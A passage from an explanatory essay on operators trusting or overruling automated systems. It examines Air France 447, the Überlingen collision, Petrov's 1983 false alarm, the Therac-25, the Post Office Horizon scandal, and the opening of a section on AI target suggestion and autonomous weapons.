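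The crew also had little practice at flying by hand at that height. In the previous six months, the flying pilot had flown 368 hours but made only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. Ten minutes of hand flying around each would total less than six hours, none of it in the cruise. Only the captain had a stall exercise at cruising height in his training record. He had done it in about 1990 on a different type of aircraft, and he was resting when Flight 447 began to stall.

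The cockpit made it harder for the crew to work out what was happening. The monitoring copilot read out messages about two consequences of the blocked probes, the loss of automatic thrust and the change of control law. The appeal judges thought an early message explaining the cause would have helped the crew react properly. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows a pilot where to steer, also disappeared and came back several times. It returned in a mode that holds a vertical speed, so it may have encouraged the pilot to continue a climb he should have stopped.

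The pilot may also have thought the aircraft was going too fast. The BEA writes that pilots consider overspeed a serious danger, although modern airliners are much less vulnerable to it than older designs. By 02:12 he had pulled up and closed the throttles, which would make sense if the aircraft were too fast but would be disastrous if it had stalled.

Finally, the probes had failed before. Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002, according to an Associated Press investigation described in WTOP News' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026). By the day of the crash, it knew of 20 cases of icing at high altitude, according to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris*, an Agence France-Presse report on the judgment. None of those flights had crashed, so with flight 447 the failure rate was one in 21 known cases, or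 about 5 percent. Airbus could take the earlier flights as evidence that competent crews coped, and the record does suggest that flight 447's crew did worse than most. The true failure rate was also probably lower, because some crews would not have reported an incident. But it would have to be hundreds of times lower for pilots to be a good enough safeguard.

The probes best explain why the emergency began, and the pilot's inputs best explain why it became dangerous. The crew's failure to understand the situation explains why it lasted until impact better than poor handling does. The pilots were experts at supervising an aircraft that would not let them stall it, but when the autopilot disconnected, they had to fly one without that protection.

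### Which skills fade

Research on other pilots supports this distinction between handling an aircraft and understanding what it is doing. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, by NASA researcher Stephen Casner with Geven and other colleagues, examines how prolonged use of automation affects manual flying. The team tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, in three phases of flight and at three levels of automation: with the automatic systems on, by hand, and by hand from the raw instrument readings. The researchers measured the percentage of tasks on which pilots made at least one operationally significant error in speed, altitude or course, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

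The pilots' manual skills were better than many critics of automation would expect. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that their aircraft control and instrument scanning remained strong, even though they said they seldom practised. They were weaker at mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of their position was "flat-out intellectual work", and that the more worrying problems appeared there.

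Research in the 1970s had found a similar pattern in pilots who took a break from flying. Their well-learned motor skills lasted, but their ability to carry out procedures from memory declined markedly within a few months. The crew of flight 447 had such a procedure for unreliable airspeed readings but never began it.

Casner's team tested only sixteen pilots, and losing track of position is a different problem from failing to recognise a stall. The team also did not follow the same pilots over time, so the study cannot show how quickly their skills faded. Still, it casts doubt on the usual remedy of telling pilots to switch off the autopilot more often. An hour of hand-flying on a clear day mainly exercises the skills that last. Crews would probably gain more from practising sudden, confusing failures in a simulator, where they have to work out what is wrong before they act.

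### Acquitted in 2023, convicted in 2026

The criminal case against Air France and Airbus took almost 17 years to reach a conviction. Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) gives the main dates. Investigating judges dismissed the case in August 2019, but in May 2021 an appeal chamber sent both companies to trial for involuntary manslaughter. The trial court acquitted them on 17 April 2023. It found that they had been careless, but that nobody had shown with certainty that their mistakes caused the crash. Prosecutors, who had asked the trial court to drop the charges, appealed ten days later.

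The appeal hearing ran from 29 September to 27 November 2025. On 21 May 2026 the Court of Appeal convicted both companies and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Each fine comes to just under €1,000 for each person who died.

The judges took a broader view of causation. According to Boursorama, they relied on case law under which any fault that contributed to an accident can support a conviction, even if it was not the only cause. They found four such faults by Airbus:

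- It did not give crews an early message explaining the failure.
- It did not introduce a new stall-recovery procedure before the accident.
- It kept the probe failure in the "major" category instead of raising it to "hazardous".
- It did not properly inform the airlines.

The judges found that Air France had not trained its pilots adequately for this situation and had paid too little attention to its crews' reports of icing in 2008 and 2009.

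The causal argument is more convincing for the safety rating than for the stall-recovery procedure. A "hazardous" rating could have led regulators to order corrective action or ground the aircraft, which might have prevented the emergency. Boeing also rated a false activation of MCAS as "major", again expecting pilots to cope. A stall-recovery procedure helps only a crew who know they have stalled, and this crew never worked that out.

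The court also defended the pilots more strongly than its reasoning required. ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, as saying that "nothing can be held against them" and reports that the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". These statements are hard to reconcile with the BEA's account of the flight. If each contributing fault is enough for a conviction, the companies could be guilty even if the pilots had also made serious mistakes, which the court did not rule out.

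Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court. Airbus objects in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the judgment contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the prosecutors' position at the first trial and the acquittal. It wants the court to review the legal questions, which are likely to include how certain a causal link must be.

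## Obeying or overruling an alarm: the Überlingen collision and the Soviet false alarm of 1983

The pilots of flight 447 did not act on a correct stall warning. A crew's choice is harder when a person's instruction contradicts the machine's. On 1 July 2002, near Überlingen in southern Germany, an air traffic controller told the Russian crew of a Tupolev airliner to descend while their collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb. They descended into a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft whose pilots were following the same kind of system, and all 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a computer's report of American missile launches to be false.

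### How TCAS separates two aircraft

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works without help from the ground. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and times the replies to measure distance. A directional antenna gives the bearing, and the reply contains the altitude. Every second, the computer recalculates the time until the aircraft will be closest. According to the German accident investigators' report on the collision, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), TCAS gives cruising aircraft a "traffic advisory" 48 seconds before closest approach, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds it gives a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend.

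If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers exchange their choices by radio so that one crew climbs and the other descends. If both computers pick the same direction at once, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. The system assumes that pilots will start to respond within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute.

The Tupolev and the Boeing were at almost the same height when they received their resolution advisories, 36 seconds before they collided. The table gives rough estimates of the vertical gap between them under different choices. The estimates use the Tupolev's actual descent of about 1,100 feet, and TCAS's standard response for the manoeuvres that did not happen.

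| Tupolev crew | Boeing crew | Vertical gap (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| Climb, obeying TCAS | Descend, obeying TCAS | 1,500 |
| Climb, obeying TCAS | Stay level | 750 |
| Descend, obeying the controller | Stay level | 1,100 |
| Descend, obeying the controller | Descend, obeying TCAS | None |

It was worse for only one crew to obey TCAS than for neither to, because the Tupolev would have passed well below the Boeing if both crews had ignored it.

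### Fifty seconds over Lake Constance

Swiss controllers in Zurich were responsible for this part of German airspace. The times below are in UTC and come from BFU.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:30:11 | The Tupolev's crew first call Zurich. Both aircraft are at 36,000 feet, 64 nautical miles apart |
| 21:33:24 | A conflict alert goes off at the neighbouring control centre in Karlsruhe |
| 21:34:42 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
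| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | His message ends. TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both start to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear them |
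| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest at about 21:15, under an unofficial arrangement that managers had tolerated for years. The controller also had to guide a delayed Airbus into Friedrichshafen on another frequency, which meant rolling his chair to a second workstation.

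Technicians were changing the centre's computers that night, which disabled the visual warning of converging aircraft and the main telephone lines. The backup telephone was faulty, and the controller tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen on it. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict and tried eleven times to telephone the responsible controller in Zurich, but could not reach him. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but their rules required them to consult him first.

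To keep the aircraft properly separated, the controller needed to give his instruction by 21:33:49, a minute before he did. When he saw the Tupolev start to descend, he thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds and did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. Nobody had yet activated the link that would have sent TCAS advisories to controllers automatically. An audible conflict alert went off at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room heard it.

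### What the Tupolev's crew had learned

The instructor in command of the Tupolev had ordered the descent just before TCAS advised a climb. The copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, objected that TCAS was advising them to climb. The instructor answered, "He is guiding us down." The controller's second instruction ended the discussion. The controller also told them that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. The crew had already seen the Boeing's lights, but at night they could not judge its height from the lights.

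Their rules contradicted each other. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets global standards, warned in one document against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS advisory, but in another preserved pilots' "best judgement and full authority" over how to resolve a conflict. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control but told pilots not to delay or modify their response to it. The Tupolev's manual called a visual lookout and obedience to controllers the most important protection against collisions. It prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS, yet listed the response to a "climb" advisory as a recommendation.

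Even the Russian right-of-way rules favoured the wrong choice, because they required a pilot to descend on seeing converging traffic on the left, where the Boeing was. But German rules applied, and the BFU thought right of way had no practical importance in this encounter.

Training did little to resolve the contradictions. The Tupolev's pilots had studied TCAS in class and practised in a parked aircraft, but not in a simulator. According to their airline, they had never faced a TCAS alert in service. The Boeing's pilots had rehearsed advisories in a simulator and began to descend within about two seconds of receiving one.

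The BFU named two immediate causes, the controller's late response and the Tupolev crew's decision to continue descending against the advisory. The second is a fair description of what happened, but it gives little reason to blame the pilots, who had 36 seconds to settle a question that regulators had left open for years. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators mostly criticised Skyguide, the company that ran the Zurich centre. Skyguide accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

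The design of TCAS also contributed. The system kept advising the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb while both were descending, less than 100 feet apart in height. Engineers had already developed a modification that would have reversed the advisories. Simulations by Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, showed that the reversal would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed the new instruction. They also showed that the original advisories would have worked if both crews had obeyed them.

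### The rule after Überlingen

A near-collision in Japan had shown the danger 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001 a trainee controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one to descend. That aircraft's TCAS advised a climb, but the captain followed the controller and descended. The other crew also descended, as their TCAS advised. The aircraft narrowly missed each other, and the violent last-second manoeuvre injured about 100 people. Japanese investigators published their final report in July 2002, the same month as the Überlingen collision.

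In November 2003 ICAO made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. ICAO already barred controllers from redirecting an aircraft once its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but that rule depended on the controller hearing the report.

A drawback of the rule is that the controller may know about traffic that TCAS cannot detect, such as an aircraft without a working transponder, but such aircraft are rare at cruising height. In a conflict between two equipped aircraft, TCAS has more recent data than the controller, and only TCAS coordinates what both crews do.

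The rule has not ensured compliance. Eurocontrol has continued to find, through its monitoring, crews who respond late, too weakly or in the wrong direction. This is not surprising, since the Tupolev's manual already prohibited manoeuvring against an advisory.

### Five missiles on a Soviet screen

Petrov had more time than the Tupolev's crew, and his job was to decide whether an alarm was real. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 he was commanding a bunker south of Moscow whose staff checked satellite warnings of a missile attack before passing them to the main warning centre. The Soviet Union had brought the satellites into its command system only that year. Ground radars could give perhaps 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites were meant to extend that to about 30.

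Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain how sunlight could have set off the alarm. The satellites detected missiles by the infrared glow of their exhaust. Cosmos 1382, the satellite on watch, was almost 32,000 kilometres up and viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle. Its designers chose that angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the natural infrared light from below.

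When the alarm sounded, the satellite, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were in a straight line. High clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors from above most of the air that would have absorbed it. The computer reported five launches, one after another, possibly as different clouds caught the light. The researchers could calculate the alignment, but the clouds are their guess. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit to provide a second view.

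Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm come from his own later accounts. He believed that the United States would start a war only with a massive attack, so an attack with five missiles made no sense to him. Physics Today adds that he distrusted the satellites and that the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual.

The small number of missiles was probably his best evidence, because it did not fit the attack he expected. But that inference depended on an assumption about American plans, and a small first strike against Soviet leaders might have looked much the same. His distrust of the satellites was reasonable, but he would have had the same reason to distrust a true warning. The radars provided an independent check, since they detect a missile itself rather than its heat. At first, though, empty radar screens were little evidence of a false alarm. If the radars gave 15 minutes'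 warning and the satellites gave 30, the screens would also have been empty for the first 15 minutes of a real attack.

Petrov's testimony is also the main source for the pressure he faced. His account suggests that the General Staff were calling him for more information. Forden and colleagues infer from this that the General Staff may have received the warnings automatically. Petrov also believed that investigators later tried to make him a scapegoat for flaws in equipment that the authorities had rushed into service. These claims are plausible, but the researchers cite no official record for them.

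The evidence does not establish that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though popular accounts often credit him with it. Pavel Podvig, one of the three researchers, has since pointed out that Petrov could neither order a retaliatory launch nor stop one. False alarms were fairly common, and officers had procedures for checking them. A preliminary order from the leadership would only have enabled the system to transmit a launch command, and the leaders would have decided to fire only after direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If frightened leaders had followed these procedures, a mistake by Petrov would have removed one of several safeguards. Podvig still considers Petrov's conduct commendable.

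### False attacks on American screens

The United States also had false alarms in this period. On 9 November 1979, simulated data entered the live computers of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, and produced signs of a mass missile attack, according to the GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

A faulty chip caused the next serious alarm, on 3 June 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report on an investigation by two senators, explains what went wrong. NORAD tested its lines to other command posts by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines,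 and 18 seconds later showed more. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to start their engines.

Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. Strategic Air Command also received data directly from some of the satellites and radars, and these showed no missiles. The numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. The staff had much better evidence than Petrov, because they could compare NORAD's message with the measurements it was supposed to summarise.

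Accounts differ on how dangerous the alarm was. Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to launching a nuclear war, because trained people evaluated the warnings at every stage. In 1985 GAO told Congress that the false alarms had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators were right that starting a bomber's engines is far from sending it to attack. But on 3 June the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

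NORAD changed the format of its test messages, and Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. The comparison makes a false alert less likely, but it takes time that crews would need to escape a real attack.

Frequent false alarms create another risk. In the 18 months to the end of June 1980, American command posts held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, and none of the threats was an attack. Hart and Goldwater worried that staff might fail to recognise a real attack that followed false data.

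### When to obey

Petrov and the Tupolev's crew differ most in what other people needed from them. The Boeing's pilots were relying on the Tupolev to climb as they descended, and they had no way of knowing that it wouldn't. Petrov's superiors needed him to check the alarm, so an officer who confirmed every warning would have been useless to them.

The two errors also had different consequences. Obeying an unnecessary TCAS advisory usually means a brief climb or descent, while ignoring a necessary one can kill everyone aboard. Petrov could have helped to start a war by confirming a false attack. Dismissing a real one would have left Soviet leaders with less warning time, but the radars would still have detected the missiles. The American bomber crews could start their engines on weak evidence because they could shut them down again.

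Petrov could also expect better evidence if he waited. The Tupolev's crew had only seconds, and their second opinion came from a controller whose picture of the traffic was older than the TCAS data. His radar's independence from TCAS did not make it a better guide.

The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado in 2003 had little more time to decide than the Tupolev's pilots, and the Army had trained them to trust their system. But no other crew was relying on them to fire, whereas pilots who obey TCAS rely on the other aircraft's crew to obey it too. The Patriot crew also could not undo a missile strike. The argument for obeying TCAS without hesitation therefore does not justify training Patriot crews to obey their system in the same way.

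## Therac-25 and Post Office Horizon: operators who reported faults and were not believed

Stanislav Petrov's job gave him the authority to reject a computer's report. The hospital staff who used the Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine, did not have that authority, nor did the people who ran British post offices using an accounting system called Horizon. When they reported faults, the organisations responsible for the systems replied that they were working correctly. The Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and Horizon showed losses that led to hundreds of wrongful convictions.

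### How the Therac-25 lost its interlocks

Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents. Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, from public documents.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, and a filter spread out and weakened the resulting X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. If the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable in the electron position, neither the target nor the filter stood between the beam and the patient.

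The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks, which blocked the beam unless the equipment was in a safe position. AECL did not duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software. Yet its first safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out the software, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a university course page. The analysis did include a four-in-a-billion chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode, but AECL did not justify the figure.

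After the accidents, a physicist in Chicago found one of the Therac-25's programming faults in the older Therac-20 as well, where it had blown fuses but hurt nobody. This is unusually direct evidence that the older machine's interlocks would have saved lives on the Therac-25.

### An edit within eight seconds

Two of the overdoses happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. The cause was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which parts of a program finish their work. It required the following sequence:

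1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen, which told the program that the prescription was complete.
2. One part of the program read the entry, selected the strong beam and began setting the magnets that steer it. This took about eight seconds.
3. The operator noticed her mistake, moved the cursor back up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom before the eight seconds were over.
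4. The program was supposed to check for edits while it set the magnets. A coding error made it stop checking after the first magnet, so it kept the X-ray beam.
5. Another part of the program read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. The screen showed the right prescription. The operator started the treatment, and the strong beam struck the patient.

The fault occurred only when the operator typed quickly. The Tyler operator triggered it because she was experienced and fast. The need for speed also helps to explain why AECL's engineers could not reproduce it.

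The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet attached to the machine described this as a "dose input 2" error, and the hospital had no other documentation of the code. The display also wrongly showed that the patient had received far too little radiation, because the beam had overwhelmed the sensors that measured the dose. The error only paused the machine, and when the operator pressed the one key needed to resume, it fired again.

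She had good reason to think the message was trivial. The Therac-25 constantly displayed such codes, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. One operator had been told about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose virtually impossible. People learn to dismiss an alarm that sounds 40 times a day without anyone being harmed, and the Therac-25's operators could not tell from the codes whether a fault was dangerous.

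### The maker's denials

AECL's replies to the hospitals were more confident than its evidence allowed.

| Date | Place | Harm to the patient | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Told the hospital's physicist that the failure he suspected was impossible |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | Severe hip injury; died of cancer that November | Blamed a switch, though it could not reproduce the fault |
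| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Burns in a striped pattern; survived | Wrote that neither the machine nor the operator could have caused them |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Died about five months later | Said the machine could not overdose a patient, and suggested an electric shock |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Died within three weeks | Reproduced the fault with the hospital's help |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Died that April | Found a second software fault |

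Three of the six patients died from their overdoses, although the last already had terminal cancer.

After the Hamilton accident, AECL changed the switches that sensed the turntable's position and claimed that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. AECL could not have known that, because it had not established what caused the accident. According to Leveson and Turner, the Yakima machine was modified in September 1985 and burned a patient that December.

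AECL also did not tell hospitals about one another's accidents. It told Yakima that it knew of no similar injuries, and it told Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, much the same after the first overdose there, although by then it knew about Hamilton. Hager therefore had to judge what looked like an isolated event he could not explain. Neither AECL's engineers nor an independent check for electrical faults found anything wrong with his machine. The hospital put it back into service, and the second overdose happened four days later.

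This time Hager took the machine out of use at once and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They repeated the entry and the edit until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will, and found that it depended on typing speed. AECL's engineer still couldn't reproduce the fault until Hager told him to type faster.

AECL then told hospitals to remove the cap from the key that moved the cursor up and to tape its switch open. This prevented that edit, but AECL's letter did not explain the danger. The second Yakima overdose had a different cause. A counter in the program returned to zero on every 256th pass, and whenever it did, the program skipped a check on the turntable. After this accident, American and Canadian regulators had hospitals stop using the machine for routine treatment, and AECL added independent hardware protection.

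Leveson and Turner caution that coding errors like these are unusual and most computer-related accidents come from situations the requirements omitted or mishandled. An interlock can protect against both kinds of error if it is truly independent. Leveson warned in a later retrospective, *The Therac-25*, that software now often controls the hardware backups too.

### How a shortfall became a theft

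Fujitsu supplied Horizon to the Post Office, which had introduced it in all its branches by 2000. Most branches were run by subpostmasters, who were self-employed and often kept a shop in the same building. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash a branch should hold. The subpostmaster counted the cash, and if the total was lower than Horizon's figure, the difference was a shortfall.

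The calculation could not distinguish missing money from a wrong record. If a fault added £1,000 to the expected cash, the branch would appear to have lost £1,000 although nobody had taken anything. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, a subpostmaster transferred £8,000 to an outreach branch. The screen appeared to freeze, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The outreach branch had £8,000 but Horizon's records showed £32,000, so it appeared to be £24,000 short.

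The Post Office treated shortfalls as debts, relying on contracts that made subpostmasters responsible for losses caused by carelessness or error. Subpostmasters who couldn't explain a shortfall often paid it from their savings. Others declared that the figures matched so they could open the next day, which exposed them to charges of false accounting. The Post Office investigated these cases itself and brought many of the prosecutions, so a subpostmaster who blamed the computer could appear to be making an excuse for theft.

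That suspicion had some basis, since real thieves would also blame the computer. The error was to infer from Horizon's general reliability that a particular shortfall must be genuine. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month and a fault corrupts one account in 10,000. That produces 12 false shortfalls a year. If theft produces another 12, half of the shortfalls are false, even though the system gets 99.99 percent of accounts right.

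Comparing complaints from different branches would have been a better test than judging each subpostmaster's honesty. But many subpostmasters who called the Post Office's helpline remember being told that nobody else had the problem. AECL had given hospitals similar assurances.

### The supplier's expert

In 2010 Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, gave expert evidence for the Post Office at the trial of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey accused of stealing about £74,000. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

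The Post Office's prosecutions relied on Jenkins, who knew Horizon far better than anyone the defence could call. That made him a natural witness, but he was a poor independent check because he worked for the company whose product was in dispute, and a court had little chance of discovering what he left out. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister at a firm that prosecuted for the Post Office, advised that Jenkins had known of bugs and failed to mention them in his evidence. Clarke thought this had put the Post Office in breach of its duties as a prosecutor. Jenkins told the public inquiry in 2024 that he had not understood an expert witness's duties to the court. If so, the Post Office and its lawyers should have explained them to him.

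The High Court examined Horizon in 2019, after about 550 former subpostmasters sued. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) found that the original version was "not remotely robust". The Law Gazette reports that Fraser found bugs could cause apparent discrepancies in branch accounts. His appendix, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects*, lists the bugs with the years in which they occurred. He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied.

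Fraser accused the Post Office of "a simple institutional obstinacy", in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly. He compared its defence of Horizon to maintaining that the earth is flat. By the trial, experts for both sides agreed that Horizon had many bugs, so the Post Office could no longer claim to rely on expert opinion.

About 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*. Some went to prison, and others lost their money or their standing in their communities. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. He also concluded that some senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors. By 30 September 2026 the Horizon redress schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according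 to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

### The presumption that the computer is right

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) traces this to an older presumption about mechanical instruments. Parliament reversed the presumption for computers in 1984 through section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, which required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament later repealed that section on the Law Commission's advice, and the presumption returned in 2000, as Horizon reached every branch.

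A defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant is unlikely to have such evidence without access to the system. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs and bug records, so the rule required subpostmasters to produce evidence that their accusers controlled.

The best argument for the presumption is that most computer evidence is routine. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, told the House of Lords in February 2026 that it includes text messages, emails, medical records and driving-licence printouts. She feared that requiring proof for all of it could halt the criminal courts, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* adds that changing the rule would not stop a party misleading the court about its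 system. The ministry blames the Horizon convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence.

Both points have some force. The courts kept working for years under section 69, but they handled far less digital evidence then. Section 69 might not have saved Misra, since the Post Office could have called Jenkins to say that Horizon was working. Still, convenience is a poor reason to accept a contested accounting record that is the only sign of a crime, even if it is a reason to accept a text message that nobody disputes. Mason (2025) objects in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* that computer scientists themselves do not presume all software to be reliable.

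Reformers in the Lords proposed two replacements for the presumption in 2026. The first, in February, would have restored section 69. The second, in March, would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, the court thought nobody reasonably could, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the March amendment after discussions with Levitt. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, had the impression that Levitt meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead.

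The bill became the Victims and Courts Act in spring 2026. The ministry's call for evidence on the presumption closed in April 2025, and its page still showed no response in September 2026. The presumption therefore appears to remain in force, though the court rules may change.

Under the March amendment, nobody has to prove an undisputed email, which removes most of the objection about routine evidence. Levitt herself saw a stronger case for change where a conviction rests solely or mainly on computer evidence, as it did in many of the Horizon cases. Arbuthnot cited a letter in which she said that France, Germany and India all require more proof of reliability than England does, and he observed that their courts still function.

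Neither approach is enough without access to the system. Parallel Parliament records Baroness Kidron asking how a defendant could make a case without that access. A court should at least order the owner of a disputed system to hand over the system's error logs and record of known bugs.

A proposed US federal rule would hold machine-generated evidence to the standard for expert testimony when no expert presents it, but would exempt simple instruments such as thermometers. Critics said it could also cover routine location data and surveillance footage, and in June 2026 a committee sent it back for revision, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The rule would not have covered a case like Misra's, in which an expert vouched for the system.

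### Who can act on a fault report

Hager could stop one Therac-25, but there were ten others. AECL had heard about accidents at several hospitals, but it had a commercial interest in believing its product was safe. American law at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries from medical devices to the regulator. AECL therefore largely controlled what the regulator heard, and only the regulator could act everywhere. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990. Subpostmasters were worse off, because they had to report Horizon's faults to the Post Office, which was demanding money from them.

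Aircraft and weapons also need a way for fault reports to reach someone who can suspend the system and has no stake in keeping it in service. Some of the units that needed to know about Patriot's false tracks in 2003 were never told, and Boscombe Down's testers could only advise on the Chinook. Whoever receives the reports should see them from every site, because a fault that looks like one operator's mistake may be obvious once ten operators have described it.

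A Patriot crew who stop to investigate a real missile may be killed before they finish, but the Post Office and the Tyler operator could have checked first with little harm. The Post Office had months to examine a shortfall before it charged anyone, and the Therac-25 had already paused when the operator pressed the key to continue. AECL and the Army also had more time than a Patriot crew. AECL had three weeks between the two overdoses at Tyler, and the Army had ten days between shooting down the Tornado and shooting down Nathan White's F/A-18.

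## AI in targeting and weapons: the dispute since 2023

The computers in Patriot and Horizon followed rules that programmers had written. Many newer military systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples. Armed forces can use such programs in two ways. A target-suggestion system picks out people or objects that may be worth attacking, and humans decide whether to attack them. An autonomous weapon picks out a target and attacks it without human approval. Governments have mostly argued about autonomous weapons, but some of the most serious allegations from recent wars concern target suggestion.

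### Who selects the target

The last three categories in the table come from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive applies only to weapons, so it probably does not cover software that just produces a list of targets. Tan gives the Switchblade and Harpy examples.

| System | Who selects the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target suggestion | A person, helped by a list or a score | Lavender, described below |
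| Semi-autonomous weapon | An operator, though the weapon may steer itself to the target | Early Switchblade 600 drones |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | Patriot in automatic mode |
| Autonomous weapon without supervision | The weapon | Israel's Harpy, which could find and attack radars by itself in the early 1990s |

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on how its operators are told to use it as well as on its engineering. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision. But according to Tan, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. A change of doctrine could therefore make the same drone an autonomous weapon without any change to its hardware.

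### How a learned classifier goes wrong

Engineers had written the criteria that led Patriot's computer to classify the Tornado as a missile, so the RAF board could recommend how to narrow them. Developers of a learned classifier instead collect examples that people have labelled, say, "militant" or "civilian", and a training program adjusts the classifier to match those labels as often as possible, so nobody writes the criteria it uses.

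One of the simplest kinds of classifier gives each person a score, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Each x is a measurement, such as how often the person changes phones, and the training program sets each weight w. The classifier marks everyone whose score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more militants but also marks more civilians, so whoever sets it decides how to balance false alarms against misses. More complex classifiers may have millions of weights.

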